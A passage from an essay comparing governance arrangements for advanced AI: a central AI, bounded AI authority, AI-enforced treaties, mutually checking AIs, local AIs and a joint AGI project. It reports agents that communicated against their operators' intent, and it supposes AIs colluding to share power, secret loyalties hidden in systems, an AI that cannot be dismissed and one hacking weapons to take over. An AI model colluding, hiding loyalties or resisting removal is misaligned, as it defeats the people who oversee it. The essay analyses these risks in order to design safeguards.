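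In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity as a whole could lose control in this way, without any AI seizing power. In their account, institutions serve people partly because of votes and consumer choices, but also because they depend on human work. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably content. If AI can do the same work, the state needs its people less and can more easily ignore them.

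Competition then makes the change hard to stop. A company that keeps its human staff may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that slows down may fall behind its rivals. The effects also reinforce one another, since those who profit from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, even if each step looked reasonable at the time.

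In an online comment on the paper, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that this would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI do what its designers intended. He argued that people could then have AI advisers that warned them of the danger and helped them prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues believe that aligning individual systems would not be enough, because the pressure comes from competition between institutions. The disagreement is partly about whether well-advised people could coordinate in time.

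A central AI would change this dispute in two ways. It could require every polity to keep trained staff, which would remove much of the competitive pressure because no polity would fall behind the others by keeping them. But if people's sub-agents were all copies of the central AI, they would have no independent AI advisers. They would have to rely on the central AI to warn them that they were becoming too dependent on it, and to make them pay for the skills needed to replace it.

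Polities could protect some of these skills themselves. A city might have its engineers run the waterworks without the sub-agent for two weeks every year, when the tanks are full. This would show whether they could still do it and give younger staff some practice. Service would probably be worse during those weeks, and residents would have to accept that even if the sub-agent had never given them a reason to shut it down.

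## Arrangements that keep coordination without a single ruler

Countries could get some of the benefits of a central AI without giving any AI the highest authority. They could limit an AI to one job and keep the power to dismiss it. They could sign treaties that their own AIs enforce, have several AIs check one another, or let each community run its own AI. Some writers want a group of countries to build the first AGI together, so that no single country controls it.

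A secret weapon is the hardest case for all of these arrangements. Suppose a laboratory in Country A is engineering a deadly virus that will be ready in 30 days, and Country B suspects this.

### An AI with a limited job

Rost sets five conditions for a bounded AI authority:

1. An AI far more capable than any human institution has a defined role in a government with several levels.
2. A constitution limits that role to a specified field, such as checking whether countries obey a treaty.
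3. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything else.
4. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role.
5. The role needs regular renewal.

The minimal version of the 10,101-agent government nearly meets the first three conditions but fails the last two, because nobody can dismiss the central AI.

In the virus case, the bounded AI might notice unusual equipment orders and report the laboratory. Rost doesn't specify who would then use force. If countries keep all the soldiers, they have to agree within 30 days on what to do, and some may refuse to act. If the AI has its own drones, it can close the laboratory the same day, but people can suspend the AI only if they can also stop the drones. Country A might claim that it is making a vaccine, and an independent court could then order an inspection and decide whether the AI has stayed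 within its field.

Rost adds that the people who hold the override must be able to use it with the abilities they have. A council meets this requirement if it can suspend the AI by a simple vote and cut off its electricity, but not if it must first prove a flaw in the AI's reasoning.

Governments may prefer a body that is too weak. After the 2008 financial crisis, they set up the Financial Stability Board to watch over the world's financial system but, as Rost notes, gave it no power to enforce its recommendations. A bounded AI with the same limits would threaten nobody's independence, but it might only be able to publish a warning about the virus.

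A single inspector can also miss things. If the AI overlooks the laboratory, perhaps nobody else is looking. Rost therefore suggests that any workable version would need several AIs that check one another, and should keep to fields where people can judge the results for themselves.

### Treaties that AIs enforce

In the treaties that MacAskill sketches, each country's own AIs would stop it from cheating. For example, Countries A and B would first write a treaty banning engineered viruses. Both would then build their military and police AIs to put the treaty above their government's orders, and each would inspect the other's AIs to confirm this. If a minister in Country A ordered the creation of such a virus, A's police AIs would refuse to help and close the laboratory, so Country B would not have to invade.

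The two countries would also need a way to settle disputes about what the treaty means. In MacAskill's plan for a national constitution, the working AIs consult one AI that understands the original text. The two countries could share such an interpreter, but it would have final authority over everything the treaty covered. They could instead appoint human arbitrators, who would be slower and easier to dismiss.

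The plan depends on inspectors reading an AI's goals from its parameters. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill expects this to be possible in principle after further advances, but nobody can do it reliably today. Inspectors would also have to examine every military and police AI in both countries. If Country A gave one of its 1,000 separately trained systems a secret loyalty, inspectors who examined 100 at random would have a 10% chance of picking that system. If all 1,000 ran the same model, inspectors would need to examine the model only once, but they would also have to confirm that every machine ran it.

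*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that countries might spend billions of dollars to defeat these checks. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them.

Changes to computer chips could make some of the checking easier. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a mechanism to AI chips that would act as a trusted third party, so that countries could prove they were following a rule without revealing their secrets. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes two uses for the mechanism: the chips could verify compliance while governments handled any retaliation, or the chips could enforce international rules directly. Enforcement by chips would be faster, but whoever could change the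 rules would have power over much of the world's computing. Either way, the chips would reveal how people used AI, and inspectors would still have to visit the laboratory.

Rival countries can also make such treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of AI training runs and track chips to verify the limits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001 led to deep and fairly quick cooperation, even among rivals. It adds that even in such a crisis, countries might cooperate only if they can verify each other's compliance.

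How much enforcement a treaty needs depends on what countries believe they would gain by breaking it. In the fishing game, each polity did better by fishing whatever the others did. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the race to superintelligence is different because it is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as it believes the others will too. For example, Country A's gains might be:

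| | Country B holds back | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| Country A holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Country A races | 3 | 1 |

Country A does better by holding back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. Verification that raises A's confidence above that level is therefore enough to give A reason to hold back, without penalties. But if A believes that racing alone would bring it 5 instead of 3, it does better by racing whatever B does, and the treaty needs penalties. *The Manhattan Trap* is persuasive for governments that fear losing control of a superintelligence or provoking a war, but a government that expects to win safely would see its situation as the fishing game.

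Verified treaties can still fail in other ways. The Institute for Law & AI's *Treaty-Following AI* lists three: the monitoring may be too intrusive, countries may stop sharing the benefits they promised, and AI agents may exploit loopholes. For instance, an AI might obey the exact words of the virus ban but order the work from a laboratory in a country that has not signed.

### Several AIs that check one another

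Countries could divide the governing AI's job among several AIs built by different organisations. Suppose three AIs examine the evidence about the laboratory, and each holds part of the code that launches a forced inspection. The rule for combining their votes determines which mistakes are most likely. In the table below, each AI wrongly approves 5% of dangerous proposals and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones, and their mistakes are unrelated.

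| Who must approve | Dangerous proposals that pass | Sound proposals that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One AI working alone | 5% | 10% |
| Two of the three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.01% | 27% |

Requiring two of three AIs to agree protects better against abuse than relying on a single AI, and it blocks fewer justified inspections. Requiring all three to agree protects best against abuse, but it would block more than a quarter of justified inspections.

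Much of this benefit disappears if the AIs share training data and therefore make the same mistakes, as leading models from competing companies often do. If the other two AIs also approve a dangerous proposal in four out of five cases where one wrongly approves it, about 4% of dangerous proposals pass under either voting rule. Countries would have to test the AIs together on known cases to find out how independent they were.

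The AIs could also collude. OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate during the attack on Hugging Face, although their operators meant to keep them apart. Three AIs that together controlled the world's weapons could agree to share that power and ignore everyone else. Giving them different goals might make them more willing to expose one another, but it might also give them something to trade.

If one AI accused another of lying, a human court could try to find out which was right by hearing both and requiring each to point out the weaknesses in the other's case. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) mentions debate between AIs as an affordable form of oversight. Debate could help judges understand arguments they couldn't have analyzed on their own, though the more persuasive AI might still win when it was wrong.

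Mutual checks also require the AIs to stay about equally strong. Suppose all three start equal, but one becomes 20% more powerful each year and the others only 10%. After eight years, it is stronger than the other two combined. The AIs' builders would know this and might race to stay ahead, even if that meant spending less time on safety. Countries could cap each AI's computing power, but somebody would then have to enforce the caps. Rost's analysis covers a single AI, and he says an arrangement with several may deserve separate treatment.

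### Local AIs and many centres of government

Polycentric governance leaves most decisions with communities. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people who share resources such as fisheries and irrigation canals can sometimes prevent overuse for centuries without a distant government or private ownership.

One of her examples comes from Valencia in Spain, where farmers share several canals. The farmers on each canal elect an official called a syndic, and guards patrol the canal to see that nobody takes water out of turn. The syndics meet every Thursday outside the cathedral to hear disputes. They question the people involved and decide at once, but the syndic from the canal where the dispute arose takes no part in the decision.

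Ostrom found that lasting arrangements for sharing a resource tend to have several features in common. The people who use the resource help to make the rules, and the guards answer to them. Penalties start small and rise for repeated offences. Users can settle disputes without much expense, and higher authorities respect their right to organise. Large systems work in layers. For example, a canal has its own rules, while a wider body manages the river. Polycentric governance can therefore include higher levels of government, as long as the lower levels have real authority of their own.

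Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, applies similar ideas to AI in a proposal called the 6-Pack of Care, published at 6pack.care. Tang wants many local AIs, which the proposal calls *kami* after the spirits in Japan's Shinto tradition that belong to a particular river, forest or tree. Each AI would look after one place or community, so a river's AI would have no authority over the forest. Designers would limit each AI's computing power and give it an expiry date, and it could take on new tasks only after a new democratic decision. Residents could inspect, challenge or stop using it.

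Under this proposal, a city's water AI would answer to the city instead of to a central AI. If two cities disagreed over a shared river, their AIs could share measurements and suggest a compromise under rules that both cities had accepted. A larger AI might bring the cities together for that dispute but would have no lasting power over them.

Taiwan has tried part of this. When Uber's arrival caused a conflict in 2015, the government used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements but can't reply to them. The software picks out statements that opposing groups both support, and some of these became law. By Tang's account, a later assembly on fraudulent AI-made advertisements reached more than 85% support across party lines for its proposals, and parliament passed amendments within months. These cases are evidence that software can help a divided public agree. They are weaker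 evidence about whether local AIs could govern without a strong authority above them, since Taiwan's parliament passed the laws and its government enforced them.

Others give broader reasons for having many centres of control over AI. Laukkonen and colleagues want many legitimate bodies to oversee AI because any single one might impose its own idea of a good life on everyone. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth centre of power in society, alongside the people, the state and businesses. It proposes a federal system in which the four check one another. The plan assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, so it leaves open what to do about countries without independent courts or a free press.

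The main doubt about local AIs is whether limited ones can survive next to an unlimited one. An AI that keeps acquiring computers and money will eventually have more of both than an AI that stops when its river is clean. Tang proposes making defence easier than attack, so that cooperating communities can protect themselves. This could work against theft of water or even hacking. It would be much harder against a virus, which may spread around the world from the one community that failed to stop it.

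A community might also use its independence to abuse its own members, who would have no protection if its neighbours couldn't intervene. But without a rule for how bad the abuse must be to justify intervention, any community could use alleged abuse as an excuse to attack another whose values it disliked. Local AIs would therefore still need a common set of basic rights and a court to apply them and decide when intervention is justified.

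### A joint project to build the first AGI

All of these arrangements are easier to set up if no single country controls the first AGI. Forethought's note on AGI and world government argues that it would be better for a coalition of democracies to run the first AGI project, because the project might become a world government. It says the coalition should give its members fixed and weighted votes, replace its first rules after a set time, and reassure the countries outside it. The note doesn't claim that these features are best all things considered.

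Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives a detailed plan for this, but warns that the specifics are almost certainly wrong. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build the AI and stop the training of the most advanced models anywhere else. With a monopoly, the project could slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it.

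The plan divides the project's shares, which determine the votes, as follows:

| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major ones, such as what goals to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The nine founders have 67% of the votes between them, just enough to pass anything without votes from the rest of the world.

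The check on the United States may be weaker than it seems. Companies can buy shares but get no votes. If they bought nearly all of the remaining 23%, and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold more than two-thirds of the votes. Its power would then be limited only by the requirement that the other founders agree, which the draft treaty accompanying the plan omits.

Weighting the votes avoids giving tiny countries as much say as large ones. With one vote per country, a person in any of about 100 smaller countries would have at least 100 times the voting power of an American. Fixing the weights stops a country from gaining votes by creating millions of digital citizens, but the weights would become less fair if real populations changed. Forethought accepts that preventing this kind of manipulation conflicts with keeping the weights fair.

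The plan also has physical safeguards. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. The AI's parameters would be encrypted in parts, and six founders would have to agree before anyone could use them. These measures could stop one country from seizing the AI, but they also give founders new ways to halt the project. If any founder could use the switches alone, and each had a 2% chance a year of doing so without good reason, the chance that at least one did would be about 17% a year. If three had to act together, and their mistakes were unrelated, the chance would be less than 0.1%.

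The model for these arrangements is Intelsat, the satellite organisation. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains how Intelsat's interim rules balanced American control with a say for others. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions required another 12.5%, so the United States needed some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5% if there was no agreement after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

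The permanent rules of 1973 capped the American share at 40%, and an American company lost its role as manager. This is evidence that a dominant country will sometimes give up power on schedule. But the United States needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory, and it wanted their goodwill in the Cold War. Forethought's draft treaty calls for permanent rules within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. By then, a country that controls a superintelligence might no longer need anything from its partners.

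### Who would be left out

The nine founding countries have only about 9% of the world's people. Forethought admits this is unjust to most of the others, but thinks it may be the only kind of international control the United States would accept. The plan offers outsiders cheap access to AI, a share of the profits and a promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. To qualify, they must not train very large models without permission or attack a member. The project would decide which countries had met these conditions, and would cut the rest off from all trade in AI. An outsider that feared the project would have little reason to trust a promise that only the project's members could enforce.

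Forethought also defends the exclusion in principle, arguing that moving from rule by one person to rule by a hundred million adds far more moral diversity than extending rule from there to everyone. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the likely members.

In these arguments, a vote is mainly a way to bring more opinions into the decision. People also want a vote because the decision affects them, and a voter in Germany can't consent on behalf of someone in India. The survey was about government in people's own countries, so it is weak evidence of how they would vote on a shared AI.

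*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests letting people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that build AGI. Bostrom notes that a project run by the United States alone would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He compares the options using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. A US government project would score about 0.96, even if all Americans had an equal say, while world share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92. Selling shares globally would therefore spread influence a little more widely, but people with no savings would still have almost none. Bostrom accepts that a project run by the United Nations could be more inclusive, but doubts that those who now have power and money would support it.

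### How the arrangements compare

A central AI and its alternatives differ most clearly in how they would stop a dangerous weapon, contain a bad policy and remove a bad authority.

| Arrangement | Stopping a dangerous weapon | Containing a policy error | Removing a bad authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single central AI | Fast, if it notices the weapon and wants to stop it | Poor for reserved powers, since one rule applies everywhere | Only if the AI agrees |
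| Bounded AI | Detects it fast, but may depend on countries to act | Good outside the AI's own field | People can suspend it or refuse to renew it, if they can still overpower it |
| AI-enforced treaty | Good among members, weak against outsiders and hidden AIs | Good outside the treaty's subject | Members can let the treaty expire, if it has an end date |
| Several AIs | Good, unless a veto or a shared error blocks action | Catches only errors that the AIs don't share | The others can stop one AI, but not if they collude with it |
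| Local AIs | Weakest, since one community's failure can harm all | Best, if the local AIs use different models | Each community can replace its own AI |
| Joint AGI project | Strong while it keeps its lead | Poor if everyone relies on its one model | Founders can shut it down, but outsiders can't |

The central AI's advantage in stopping weapons comes largely from speed, and the alternatives could reduce that advantage by making temporary action easier than permanent action. Intelsat's 60-day delay would be far too long in the virus case, but the rules could let 20 out of 100 countries close a laboratory for ten days and require 67 to close it for good. A mistaken vote by the 20 would then stop the laboratory's work for only ten days, and no single country could keep the laboratory open with a veto. Countries might abuse this power to disrupt a rival's research, so the rules would also need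 to limit how often the same countries could use it.

No such rule works unless somebody can enforce it against a powerful country, and a body strong enough to do that might become a singleton itself. That risk depends on how evenly the countries share military power. Suppose their forces add up to 100 units and the strongest country has 30. An enforcement body with 40 units could defeat that country, but the other countries, with 70, could still defeat the body. If the strongest country had 60 units, an enforcement body able to defeat it could also defeat the other countries, which would have only 40 combined. They could then remove the body only with the strongest country's help.

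AI makes this balance harder to keep. Armies take years to build, so countries can see when one is growing too strong. An enforcement AI that learned to take over other countries' weapons by hacking could go from 40 units to 100 before anyone had time to vote.
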